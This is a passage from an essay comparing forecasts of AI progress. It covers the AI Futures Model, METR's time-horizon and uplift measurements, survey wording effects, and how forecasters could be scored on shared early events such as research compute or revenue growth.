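Data up to 2026 can't yet show which model is more accurate, because OpenAI's compute growth isn't projected to slow until about 2028. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, which might favour the AI Futures Model. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that growth in compute for experiments is a likely cause, which would fit Whitfill and colleagues' account. Choosing between the models would require data on how much compute Anthropic's researchers had for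 experiments, as well as how fast its systems improved.

### Forecasts of different events

Forecasts often seem to give different dates for the same event when they describe different events. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task without help. Their median date for the full automation of all human occupations was 2116.

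An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task could in principle do every job. People may hesitate to hand over some jobs, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years between the two forecasts. The experts' answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked how probable an event was by a given year or by what year it would reach a given probability. The survey is therefore better evidence about the effect of wording than about either date, and the gap is a reason to be cautious when comparing any forecast for tasks with a forecast for jobs.

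The AI Futures Project has also changed the event it emphasises. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between December 2025 and April 2026. The November update focuses instead on the Superhuman AI Researcher. Its contributors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028.

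Tadepalli objects to treating that milestone as a continuation of the others. People who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think that other fields will then hold it back, for example because they lack data. METR's assessment covers only the automation of AI research, so it gives these people no reason to change their minds about what happens afterwards.

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasts have also been conditional on AI progressing as fast as technically feasible. This makes them more useful for deciding whether to slow AI down, but harder to score. If governments or companies deliberately slow development and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong.

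### Scoring everyone on the same events

A judge could ask every forecaster to predict the same observable events over the next year or two, instead of converting measures or waiting for distant milestones. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

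This kind of comparison can include people who have no forecasting model. It also tests the whole forecast, including any judgment the forecaster added, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to know which model to use. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for the arrival of the Automated Coder, but Lifland's overall forecast was mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data. If the Automated Coder arrives in 2032, Lifland's judgment will deserve more credit than the model.

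Testing forecasts of even a simple event requires an agreed measurement. In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours, then in March replaced that with a guess of over 100. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the January forecast, but METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the figure could not cleanly test either forecast. A forecasting question should specify the tasks and what happens if the measurer changes them.

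Research speed-up is closer to what the AI Futures Model is about, but it is harder to measure. METR used to run randomised trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this method is now unreliable, because developers declined to take part or left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Many also run several AI agents at once, so the time they spend on one task no longer shows how much they get done. A forecast's grade also changes when forecasters revise their estimate of past uplift. The August update says that AI 2027 scored especially badly on uplift partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario.

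Revenue is easier to count, and a forecaster can decide in advance how to interpret it. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that at least fourfold growth in AI revenue in 2026 would point towards earlier dates, and twofold growth or less towards later ones. But a company's revenue can rise because it uses more of its computers to serve customers, even if its AI systems are no more capable. Revenue can also lag behind capability, because firms need time to reorganise their work around a new system.

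Economic outcomes also arrive too late to guide many decisions. A forecaster who predicts in 2026 that AI will transform the economy by 2029 wants people to prepare before the growth figures come in. An earlier event, such as a measured research speed-up, leaves more time to prepare, but forecasters who disagree about later thresholds may agree about it. The most useful events for comparing two forecasting models therefore happen early and have very different probabilities under each model. For Whitfill and colleagues' forecast and the AI Futures Model, one such event would be a year in which growth in research compute slows but growth in time horizons does not.
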